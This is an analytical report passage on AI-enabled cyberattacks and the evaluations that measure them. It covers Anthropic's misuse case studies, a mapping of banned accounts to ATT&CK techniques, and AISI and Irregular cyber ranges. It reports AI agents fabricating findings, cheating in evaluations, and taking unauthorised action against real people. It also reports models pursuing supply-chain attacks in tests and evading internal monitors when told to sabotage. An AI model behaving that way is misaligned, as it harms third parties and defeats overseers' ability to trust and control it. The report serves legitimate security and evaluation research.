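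Google also changed the key skills it groups tests under, which are now reconnaissance, tool development, tool usage and operational security. Two of the areas that Rodriguez and colleagues called overlooked therefore have a category each, with evasion covered by operational security and reconnaissance under its own name. Persistence has no category, and exploitation no longer has the one it had in the paper.

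Google says its second set of 13 challenges expanded coverage to all seven attack types in the framework, which implies that the original 50 did not cover them all. Flynn and colleagues had described those 50 as covering "the entire attack chain". Both statements can be true, because a benchmark can include a task for every phase of an attack and still leave out a type of attack such as phishing. Google has not described the newer challenges in enough detail to show how they deal with phishing or whether any of them tests deception.

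The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google helped to found, similarly recommends that companies specify kill chain stages in their threat scenarios and analyze the bottlenecks where AI could provide meaningful uplift. The external testers of Gemini 3 Pro also based their tasks loosely on ATT&CK and on a variant of the kill chain. Both are signs that planning tests around the parts of an attack has become common, but neither independently confirms that evaluations neglect evasion or persistence.

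Google's reporting has so far made little use of the framework's main selling point, guidance for defenders. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google breaks the scores down by difficulty, not by skill or phase. Defenders can learn that the model solved nearly all the hard challenges, but not whether it failed at hiding or at something else. Google published even less for the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to the model card, as quoted by ConductAtlas, the model reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the blogger thezvi complained that Google had run the tests without giving details.

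## Anthropic's mapping of banned accounts to attack techniques

Anthropic has come closest to publishing how often attackers ask a model for help in each phase of an attack, which Google's published records do not show. In June 2026 it released counts of the ATT&CK techniques for which 832 banned accounts had used Claude, its AI model. Its earlier misuse reports described individual cases. One of those cases, an espionage campaign in late 2025, shows how a count of techniques can miss what makes an attack dangerous.

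### The case reports of 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) includes cases of data extortion, fraudulent remote employment by North Korean workers and the sale of AI-generated ransomware. The extortionist used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and hit at least 17 organisations, including healthcare and emergency services, according to Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes the ransomware seller as having only basic coding skills, which makes this case a better candidate for capability uplift than most that OpenAI and Google had reported.

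Anthropic reported that a Chinese actor in one of the August cases used Claude across "nearly all" of the ATT&CK tactics. This indicates how widely the actor used Claude, but not how much Claude contributed under each tactic.

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a larger operation. A group that Anthropic considers Chinese and state-sponsored, and labels GTG-1002, was using Claude Code to break into technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) divides the operation into six phases of the company's own and doesn't map it to ATT&CK:

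| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the campaign | Very little | Chose the targets |
| Reconnaissance | Examined the systems of several targets at once | Gave overall direction |
| Finding and testing vulnerabilities | Found flaws, wrote exploits and checked that they worked | Approved the move to active exploitation |
| Credential theft and lateral movement | Collected credentials, tested where they worked and moved between systems | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access to the most sensitive systems |
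| Data collection | Searched databases, extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Documentation | Recorded progress and findings | Probably passed the access on to other teams |

The group had built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks, assigned them to several instances of Claude, kept track of the results and moved on to the next phase. The tools Claude operated were mostly ordinary open-source programs for penetration testing, but the group had developed the means of connecting them itself.

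### Who did the work

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. In one of its two examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on review. People therefore contributed roughly 1 to 14% of the working time in these examples.

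The estimate is based on the operation's pace, number of requests and patterns of activity. These are good evidence that nobody was typing the commands, since Claude at times handled several operations per second, but much weaker evidence of who made the important decisions. A person who rejects an unpromising target in two minutes may save the group days of work while adding almost nothing to the number of requests. Anthropic also sees only what happens on Claude, so its estimate may leave out much of the work of building the software and using the stolen data.

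Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have credentials that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The group had to check its results carefully, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The operation had about 30 targets and only a handful of confirmed break-ins. It is strong evidence that an agent could carry out most steps of a real intrusion, but it doesn't show that the agent was more successful than a skilled team would have been.

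### What an observation is

The June 2026 study by Guru and colleagues covers accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It includes only accounts that Anthropic knew enough about to match to version 18 of ATT&CK. The researchers recorded 13,873 observations, which cover all 14 tactics and 482 techniques or sub-techniques. About 1% of the observations belong to ATT&CK's separate matrix for mobile devices.

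Guru and colleagues call the observations "actions", but each one seems to mean that a given account used Claude for a given technique at least once, regardless of how often. The 832 accounts had 13,873 observations, an average of 16.7 each, and the median account used Claude for 16 distinct techniques. If the researchers had counted repeated actions, the average would probably be far higher.

If this is right, GTG-1002 contributed only about 30 observations, even though it sent Claude thousands of requests at its peak. A novice who asked one question about each of 30 techniques would have contributed just as many. The study measures the range of ATT&CK techniques that accounts used Claude for, but not how much work Claude did on each one.

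### Many toolmakers, few intruders

The most common technique was developing capabilities, which 574 accounts (69%) used. Nearly all of them were writing malware. Defense evasion was the most common tactic:

| ATT&CK entry | Level | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Defense evasion | Tactic | 84.4% |
| Develop capabilities | Technique | 69% |
| Malware development | Sub-technique | 67.3% |
| Obfuscated files or information | Technique | 64.7% |
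| Data from local system | Technique | 55.9% |
| Impair defenses | Technique | 54.9% |
| Process injection (running code inside a legitimate program) | Technique | 30.3% |
| Lateral movement | Tactic | 6.5% |

Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, which made up about 100 observations, or 0.7% of the total. The account count is compatible with this small share because an account is counted if it used any lateral movement technique, while the share also depends on how many other techniques accounts used. If observations were spread evenly over the 14 tactics, each would have about 7%, ten times the share of lateral movement. Impact and exfiltration have 2.8% each, and privilege escalation has 2.4%.

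Attacks on cloud infrastructure and on the directory systems that manage accounts in company networks were also less common than their importance in real intrusions would suggest. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers use models mostly to prepare attacks, and much less to make decisions inside a network they have entered.

However, more than half of the accounts used Claude for collecting data from a local system, which an intruder does after breaking in. This is probably because the mapping records what a tool is for, regardless of when the attacker asked for it. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, for which Anthropic shared most of the same data, confirms that the mapping includes both people who had Claude write code for a technique and people who had Claude carry it out.

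If the turbine group asked Claude for a program that finds drawings on a computer, copies them and hides from antivirus software, the study would record the request under collection and defense evasion, even if the group never got into the firm's network. In the kill chain, the same request belongs to weaponization. The 84.4% for defense evasion is therefore good evidence that attackers want tools that are hard to detect. It doesn't show how many accounts used Claude to stay hidden during a break-in, because the study doesn't separate that use from requests for such tools.

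In version 18, process injection belongs to both defense evasion and privilege escalation. The researchers seem to have counted it only under defense evasion, since 30.3% of the accounts used process injection but only 22.5% used Claude for privilege escalation and impact. Counting it under both would make privilege escalation look considerably more common.

### How familiar the techniques are

Verizon, a telecommunications company that publishes a yearly study of data breaches, analysed 793 of these actors using eleven months of Anthropic's data. Guru and colleagues later added a twelfth month. The median actor in Verizon's analysis used AI for 15 techniques, and some used it for 40 or 50.

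Verizon checked whether AI was helping attackers with rare techniques. It measured rarity by counting how many of the malicious programs and hacking tools on MITRE's public list use each technique. The median for the AI-assisted observations was 55, so attackers were mostly asking for help with things that dozens of existing programs already do. Under 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with at most one known example.

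Verizon concludes that AI's main effect so far is to automate and scale techniques that defenders already know how to detect. This conclusion agrees with what OpenAI and Google found in their own records, and it is based on a count covering hundreds of actors rather than on selected examples.

Anthropic mapped everything to ATT&CK, which lists already documented behaviour, so an entirely new technique could not have appeared in the data, as Verizon acknowledges. A technique can also be rare in MITRE's list of software because intruders usually do it by hand, not because it is difficult.

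A common technique can still be new to the person who asks for it, and helping them use it would be capability uplift. Verizon itself says that AI is putting such techniques within reach of less skilled actors. The rarity figures are evidence against new kinds of attack, but they don't show how many people can now carry out known ones.

(The figures also use a smaller set of observations than one would expect. Verizon counts 9,897, almost 4,000 fewer than Guru and colleagues. The 39 accounts added in the final month would need about 100 observations each to explain the difference, far more than even the broadest actors had. Verizon must have left some observations out or counted them differently.)

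In Anthropic's data, phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network. It was the way in for 16% of the breaches Verizon recorded, about the same as the year before. Exploiting vulnerabilities made up 32% of the techniques in Anthropic's data and was the way in for 31% of the breaches Verizon recorded, up from 20% the year before.

Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing against organisations more successful, even though attackers widely use it. This is possible, but the comparison is rough. The breaches date from November 2024 to October 2025, so the two datasets share only eight months, and neither shows whether a particular breach involved AI. Phishing could also have become more successful while its share of breaches stayed stable, because the total number of breaches grew. Verizon's data leaves out fraud against individuals, where better messages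 may matter more.

### A risk score that adds

Guru and colleagues call their risk score the AI Risk Enablement Score. Its *threat* part, worth up to 35 points, covers the clarity of the user's intent, technical skill, intelligence about the user and attempts to avoid detection. Claude grades technical skill from the user's prompts and tools. The *vulnerability* part, also worth up to 35, covers how far the model could enable the harm the user wanted and how risky the interface is, with more points for Claude Code and the API than for the chatbot. The *impact* part, worth up to 30, covers actual and potential consequences.

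Risk formulas in cybersecurity usually multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack fails if any of them is missing. Anthropic adds them instead, because Guru and colleagues wanted to find the accounts that most deserve defenders' attention, including those for which one part is absent or unclear. They give two examples in which one factor is zero, so multiplying would give a risk of zero. A novice experimenting with a coding agent might produce a dangerous exploit without any harmful intent, and a criminal might build working malware that has no known victim.

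With invented scores, the difference looks like this:

| Account | Threat (of 35) | Vulnerability (of 35) | Impact (of 30) | Sum | Product, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with an accidental exploit | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0% |
| Criminal with unused malware | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 | 0% |
| Criminal behind a minor break-in | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | 9% |

Multiplying the parts would flag only the minor break-in, which ranks last when they are added. Addition is better for a company deciding which accounts to investigate, because an account with a missing piece of evidence loses some points instead of all of them. The criminal with unused malware is a slightly odd example, though, because Anthropic's impact score includes potential consequences and would probably not be zero.

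The disadvantage is that very different accounts can have the same score. An account with fifty points may belong to a careless novice or to a criminal with several victims. Guru and colleagues accept this and say the score measures how concerning a case is, not whether an attack will succeed.

### What goes with a high score

The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had a mean score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues found that lateral movement predicted a high score better than any other technique. They take this as a sign that the most worrying users have moved from preparing attacks to working inside networks.

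Some of this link may come from the scoring itself. Someone moving through a live network has probably shown clear intent and has a real victim, and both raise the score. The researchers checked for this problem with technical skill by removing it from the score. It correlated only weakly with the remaining parts (0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match), and the top six accounts kept the same order. They report no similar check for lateral movement.

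The number of techniques an account used correlated just as weakly with its score (0.27). It also varied little with skill. In Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Guru and colleagues suggest that before AI, using 16 techniques might have indicated a well-resourced group; now it mostly indicates access to a capable model.

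Guru and colleagues also report that the choice of interface made no difference to risk. This is a little surprising, because the score gives extra points for agentic tools. Perhaps those points are few, or chatbot users gained as many in other parts of the score. There were also few accounts to compare, since 80% used Claude Code.

### From 33% to 56%

The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first six months of the study to 56% in the second six months. Anthropic takes this as a sign that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed. The same behaviour receives a higher score if investigators become better at recognising intent or tracing victims.

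Changes in Claude could have had a similar effect. Part of the score depends on how much harm the model could enable, and Anthropic released more capable models during the year. A user who made the same requests in both halves might have scored higher in the second. Risk would still have increased, but more because of changes in the model than changes in the attackers.

"Medium or higher" also sounds more alarming than it is. Verizon reports that Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of the 793 actors as high or critical risk, which means seven at most. If Anthropic used the same scale in both analyses, the increase came almost entirely from accounts moving from low to medium. Many of them may have been just below the boundary, where a small rise in scores would have been enough to move them.

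The study does not support Anthropic's further claim that the number of actors using AI for cyber operations is growing. The share of riskier accounts can rise whether the total grows or shrinks, and the researchers chose accounts based on how much detail was available. The claim may well be true, but supporting it would require a count of all the accounts Anthropic investigated, adjusted for how hard the company was looking.

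The accounts' requests give some independent support for a change in behaviour. Between the two halves, account discovery (finding out which user accounts exist in a network) rose by 8.9% and automated exfiltration by 6.2%, while capability development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. All four changes suggest a shift towards work inside networks. However, Guru and colleagues call the shift "subtle" and say that the most common techniques and their frequencies hardly changed. Anthropic describes the shift as much more definite in its shorter summary of the study.

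### Thirty techniques and a score of 100

GTG-1002 received the maximum score. Guru and colleagues mapped the campaign to 30 ATT&CK techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had about as many techniques, and several low-risk accounts had more.

Anthropic attributes the difference to orchestration. Most users asked Claude for help with separate tasks, whereas GTG-1002 had Claude scan a network, decide what to examine next, steal credentials and use them to get further into the network. People still made the most consequential decisions, including those about the final exfiltration of data.

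The comparison shows that counting techniques is a poor way to judge danger. A low-risk account could reach 35 techniques by having Claude write many hacking scripts that nobody used. But the comparison does not establish that orchestration was the reason for GTG-1002's high score, because GTG-1002 also had clear hostile intent, apparent state backing and confirmed victims in government and critical infrastructure, all of which raise the score. A group that did the same damage by hand, with Claude only as an adviser, might have scored nearly as high. Separating these effects would require comparing accounts with similar intent and impact but different degrees of autonomy.

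ATT&CK nevertheless omits orchestration, and the omission matters. If the turbine group broke into the firm by typing every command, then did it again by giving an agent a single instruction, an analyst could list the same techniques for both attacks. The list would not show who chose each step, how quickly the steps followed one another or how many firms the group could attack at once. Guru and colleagues name three behaviours that had no entry in the version they used: an agent running a whole sequence of attack phases, deciding in real time where to go next, and acting without human intervention.

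All 13,873 observations fitted existing ATT&CK categories, but behaviour without an ATT&CK entry could not have been recorded as an observation. Guru and colleagues propose new categories that cut across the existing ones. This seems better than adding orchestration as another technique, because orchestration describes how an attacker combines techniques. A separate label for the degree of autonomy would let analysts keep the list of techniques and also record how the attacker carried them out.

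Anthropic was discussing such changes with MITRE in June 2026. MITRE added AI techniques in version 20 that October. These make it easier to record that an attacker used a model for a particular purpose, but they would capture orchestration only if they also described how an agent connects one action to the next.

Because version 19 split defense evasion, obfuscation (64.7% of accounts in the June figures) presumably now belongs under stealth, and impairing defenses (54.9%) under defense impairment. Many accounts did both, so adding the two percentages would count those accounts twice.

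### Orchestration after GTG-1002

Anthropic's next large misuse report came out on 10 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). It covers operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of actor the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Publicly available agent frameworks now provide much of the software GTG-1002 had to build.

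In most of the hacking cases in the report, AI carried out the operation directly or orchestrated it, while people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. This division of work is similar to that in GTG-1002, and it fits Google's statement in the same month that it had not yet seen fully autonomous attacks on real targets.

GTG-20006, a Russian espionage actor, used AI for evasion and persistence, two areas that Google DeepMind says evaluations neglect. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and also used AI for reconnaissance, initial access, collection and exfiltration. To persist, it used AI to keep its access to compromised accounts. To evade detection, its agents monitored whether security products had detected its malware, and when one had, they changed and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. The human operator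 mostly adjusted the agents' instructions.

Defenders normally slow down an espionage group by learning to recognise its tools, which forces the group to spend time and money on new ones. Anthropic argues that automated rebuilding could, "at least in theory", shift that burden back to the defenders. The case does not establish that the actor could always stay ahead. But it is much better evidence that AI helps with evasion than the 84.4% of accounts in the June study, because here the agents were maintaining tools in a live operation.

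The criminal cases involve the kind of work that was rare in the June figures. Anthropic investigated several groups of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. One affiliate used a single stolen credential to gain full control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours. Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. It then collected sign-in data for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

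Anthropic chose these cases as the most notable and novel it had found and says they are not typical, so they don't show that lateral movement and cloud attacks have become common among people who misuse Claude. The June study is still the better guide to typical misuse, although it covers only accounts that Anthropic banned and could describe in detail. None of the hacking cases in the September report involved Claude Fable or the Mythos-class models, so even the most advanced operations used Anthropic's less capable models.

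## Which attack phases evaluations test in 2026

None of the hackers described in Anthropic's September report had used the company's Mythos-class models, but evaluators had been testing those models' ability to attack simulated networks since at least April. Many of the public results come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. Others come from academic researchers and outside testing companies that AI developers bring in.

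The tests have become much more demanding since Google DeepMind said that evaluations missed parts of an attack. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the cyber tests OpenAI used at the time, which consisted of CTF challenges and five simulated networks, four of them easy. The researchers expected a security professional to be able to solve all five. By December 2026, two models had taken over a well-protected simulated network in which nobody had planted an attack path.

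A longer test takes the model through more phases of an attack, but it covers only those the testers score. A test also cannot show how well a model avoids detection if no defenders or security software are active, or how well it deceives people if the attack never involves a person.

### Crossing a company network

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The model starts with a foothold in the network but no credentials. It has to find vulnerabilities, steal credentials and move from machine to machine, according to The Decoder.

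If AISI had based the range on the turbine case, the test would begin after the group had chosen the firm, researched its staff and sent the email, and the engineer had opened the malicious document. Most of the remaining steps belong to the last phase of the kill chain, actions on objectives. In ATT&CK's terms, they are largely discovery, credential access and lateral movement. AISI describes the networks in its ranges of that period as undefended, so a model did not need to avoid detection.

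AISI reports how many of the 32 steps a model completes, as well as whether it finishes. This shows roughly where a model gets stuck, which a single flag would not. The count doesn't measure each phase separately, because the steps form a chain and a model that fails at step 10 is never tested on step 25.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. AISI reported that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, although AISI reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 in May. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts that month.

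The rise from three to six is weak evidence of progress, because a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 37% of the time if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good. The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

In July, AISI tested models that anyone can download. GLM-5.2 got about as far through The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier.

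### A better-protected network

On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) introduced Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route for an attacker. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what OpenAI's customers can get the models to do.

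AISI's hardened cyber range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and the model has to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

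AISI's main result is how often the models reached the goal. The models also had to explore the network, develop tools and move between systems, but the success rate does not measure how well they did these things.

AISI intended the models to break into the company's outward-facing machines before they could reach anything else, but a network configuration mistake let them reach protected internal systems directly. The mistake removed the initial break-in phase from the test, so the result is good evidence of what the models can do inside a network but much weaker evidence that they can get into one. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to run separate tests starting outside and inside the network.

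Models can also skip phases by cheating. In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that takes a shortcut may never use the skills the designers meant to test, and its final score would not show this.

Zero Energy had automated endpoint protection, software that monitors each computer for malicious activity. But it had no security team, human or AI, to investigate an alarm or shut the model out. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects credentials because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. The network had no real users and no cloud services.

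These conditions made the attack easier, but Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said the simulated network may still be more secure than many real companies' networks. He also said the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports.

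GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. Both models might still fail occasionally, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time would complete 12 runs without a failure about once in 20 tries. A bigger limitation is that all the runs were on the same network. AISI also tested the models only on their own and did not measure how much they could help a human attacker.

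### Outside tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level. OpenAI says it gave this rating because Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. A developer that defines its most serious level this way has a strong reason to test exploitation and much less reason to test phishing or persistence.

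Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports three sets of tests that the company ran with OpenAI. The largest, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges on real software and hardware. The model receives a security objective, such as running its own code on a database server, and has to find a way to achieve it. Astra solved 86 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

Astra solved 63% of the challenges that Irregular had predicted would be easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, so Irregular's predictions are evidently a rough guide to what models find difficult. Neither model solved any challenge in the highest category, "elite", and Irregular found no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This is compatible with the Zero Energy result, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and the two organisations tested different systems.

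CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage attack and recover from mistakes. Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once, and its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark comes close to testing orchestration, the ability that stood out in the GTG-1002 campaign, but Irregular does not report which stage a model had reached when it failed.

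The third set, Atomic Challenges, has 22 short tasks, with results broken down by skill. Astra succeeded in every attempt at attacking simulated networks and at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but it scored only 52% on evasion.

### Public benchmarks

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *PACEbench*, wanted a more realistic test than the usual CTF challenge, which tells the model which machine to attack and guarantees that it has a flaw. Their benchmark uses flaws that people have found in real software, and has 32 tasks of four kinds:

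- In 17 tasks, the model attacks one machine with one known flaw. Between 30% and 86% of human practitioners had solved each of these.
- In seven tasks there are several machines. The model doesn't know how many have flaws, and in most of these tasks some are fully patched, so it has to work out which ones to attack.
- In five tasks, the model can reach some machines only through others that it has already broken into.
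- In three tasks, a web application firewall, which blocks suspicious requests to a website, protects the target.

The second kind of task requires the model to explore the network and the third requires it to move between machines, but Liu and colleagues score only the flags it finds. A model that explores badly and one that explores well but can't exploit what it finds would both score zero.

The overall score is 0.2*A* + 0.3*B* + 0.3*C* + 0.2*D*, with one letter for each kind of task in the order above. If each letter is the number of tasks solved, as the published formula suggests, the maximum is 7.6 points. Attacks on single machines account for 3.4 of those points and attacks through a firewall for 0.6, so a model could score 92% without getting past any firewall.

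None of the seven models that Liu and colleagues tested got past one. But the best of them was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and leading models have since improved so much that the result no longer shows what they can do.

ExploitBench is narrower and measures whether a model can build a working exploit for a vulnerability that the testers give it, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). NIST is the American standards agency, and CAISI is its centre for testing AI. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra has a perfect score on ExploitBench. The benchmark can therefore no longer show whether newer models are better than Astra at this task.

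### What each evaluation scores

The table also includes the version of Google's key-skills benchmark that the company used for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. "Not described" means that the testers' published account doesn't include the information.

| Evaluation | What the model must do | What the testers score | What happens along the way | Active defences | Human target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
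| The Last Ones | Cross a company network from a foothold | Steps completed out of 32 | Credential theft, lateral movement | None | None |
| Zero Energy | Take over part of a well-protected network | Whether it succeeds | Exploration, tool building, lateral movement | Automated protection, no responders | None |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real products | Exploitation | Study of the product | The product's own protections | None |
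| CyScenarioBench | Complete an attack of several stages | Success in each scenario | Planning, recovery from mistakes | Not described | Not described |
| Atomic Challenges | Complete short tasks | Network attack, exploitation and evasion, separately | Not described | Not described | Not described |
| PACEbench | Exploit known flaws on one or more machines | Flags found | Reconnaissance, lateral movement | Firewalls in 3 of 32 tasks | None |
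| Google's key skills | Solve CTF challenges | Challenges solved, published by difficulty | Reconnaissance, tool development, evasion | Security software in some | Not described |

A phase can be missing from published results because the evaluation did not test it or because the testers did not publish the result. Zero Energy has no users to deceive, so it does not test phishing. Google tests evasion but has not published how well Gemini 3 Pro did. Testers may have good reasons to withhold details. Irregular, for example, omits technical information about the flaws Astra found because some may still be present in products people use.

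### Phishing and deception

The network and exploitation tests in the table have no human target, so they don't measure how well a model writes a deceptive email or researches its recipients. A model could get a perfect score on The Last Ones without being able to do either.

Easy tasks can still be valuable to an attacker, although some researchers may regard these as too easy to be worth testing. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) consider exploit chaining (combining several exploits in one attack) much harder than reconnaissance, in which they include writing and sending phishing emails. They are probably right about the difficulty, but knowing that a model can write a plausible email doesn't tell us how many more people it would deceive.

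AISI does test some of the relevant skills outside its cyber ranges. In early 2026 it published a method for measuring how text-based models can assist in three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios. Its "human influence" work includes large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people, which appeared in *Science* in December 2025. In June 2026 it added RealityTest, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems say they are AI when asked, in text or speech and in five languages.

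These tests partly reduce the gap by providing evidence about persuasion and deception that the cyber ranges cannot. However, changing people's opinions is different from getting them to open an attachment or reveal a password. Google's experiment with 610 people has the same limitation. RealityTest measures what a model does when someone questions its identity, not whether a scammer could use the model successfully.

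OpenAI also tests how Astra responds to requests for help with fraud and to attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the second kind of test, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests measure safeguards rather than ability, since a model that refuses to write a fraudulent message may still be able to write one.

In 2026 AISI disclosed that its agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation, although the test did not require it. The institute later examined why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other organisations rely on. It has also measured how often GPT-6 Astra attempts such attacks in simulations, and found that the model does so more often than earlier OpenAI models. The simulations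 test whether a model breaks its instructions. They provide some evidence about attacks that involve people, since Gooding describes the targets as the maintainers of open-source software, but they do not measure how well a model could phish those maintainers.

### Evasion

The gap in testing evasion has narrowed more clearly. Irregular scores evasion separately, Google includes it in one of its categories, PACEbench has three tasks with firewalls, and Zero Energy includes endpoint protection.

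Neither PACEbench nor Zero Energy tests whether a model can go unnoticed by people, though. An intruder in a defended network has to avoid giving people a reason to look, perhaps for weeks. In PACEbench, the model can try repeatedly to get a request past a firewall, and nobody investigates the failed attempts. In Zero Energy, the endpoint protection may stop a particular tool, but nobody reads its alerts. A successful run there shows that the endpoint protection did not stop the model, but it does not show that a person monitoring the alerts would have missed it.

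Irregular's evasion score is the most direct of these measures. It barely changed between models, from 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 52% for GPT-6 Astra, although Astra was far better at long scenarios and at finding flaws in real products. Irregular also reports that Astra solved 20 of the 22 Atomic Challenges at least once. Astra succeeded in every attempt in the other two groups, so the two challenges it never solved must have been evasion tasks.

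This suggests that evasion may be improving more slowly than other hacking skills, but 22 tasks are too few to show this, and Irregular does not describe what the model had to evade. The score could also have stayed the same because some tasks are easy for both models and others are too hard for either. In Google DeepMind's tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash did better at operational security than at exploitation, the reverse of Astra's result. Which skills score higher probably depends at least as much on the tasks testers choose as on the models.

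OpenAI tests another kind of evasion in its alignment work, which examines whether models behave as their developers intend. It found that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when OpenAI instructs it to carry out sabotage. This skill may not carry over to evading the security software in a cyber range, because that software monitors the victim's computers rather than the model.

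A better test of evasion would record what the defenders saw. Help Net Security's *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (2026) describes a review of 111 studies, which recommends tracking the signals security tools pick up and, where relevant, how quickly defenders respond. A model that reaches the goal after setting off 40 alarms would then get a different result from one that reaches it without setting off any.

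### Persistence

The review also gives a count of studies, which Google DeepMind's claim about neglected phases lacked. Five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, sorted experiments from 2025 and 2026 by attack phase. Persistence had the fewest studies, with five out of 111.

Even five may be too high a count, because one of the studies covers persistence only in a loose sense. In that study, an attacker used web content to plant instructions in an AI agent's long-term memory. The AI system is the victim, and the study doesn't test whether a model can help an intruder keep access to a company's network.

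The researchers did not keep their exact database queries or complete records of the studies they excluded, so others cannot fully repeat the count. It also covers only published research, not developers' private tests. But the shortage of persistence tests is large enough that it would remain despite moderate sorting errors, and it supports Google DeepMind's view that few evaluations test this phase. The count does not measure whether AI would help attackers much with persistence.

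Longer ranges don't necessarily test persistence. GPT-6 Astra's successful runs of Zero Energy took a median of 42.6 hours and must have relied on some form of continued access. But nobody tried to remove that access, and AISI only needed to know whether the model reached the goal. The review proposes counting a persistence test as successful only if the agent demonstrates that it can get back in and the testers verify that they have undone its changes afterwards.

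### Malware and command and control

Evaluations now test exploit building thoroughly. ExploitBench tests only this, while FrontierCyber also requires models to find the flaw. But an exploit only gets an attacker's code to run. The code that then spies on the user, steals files or encrypts them is separate software, and a high score on either benchmark doesn't show that a model can write that software.

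Some evaluations test malware development, but the published results provide little information about it. Google now tests it as part of tool development and published no separate malware development score for Gemini 3 Pro. None of Irregular's three groups of short tasks is about malware. In Zero Energy, the models wrote tools when they needed them, but AISI's success rate does not show how good those tools were.

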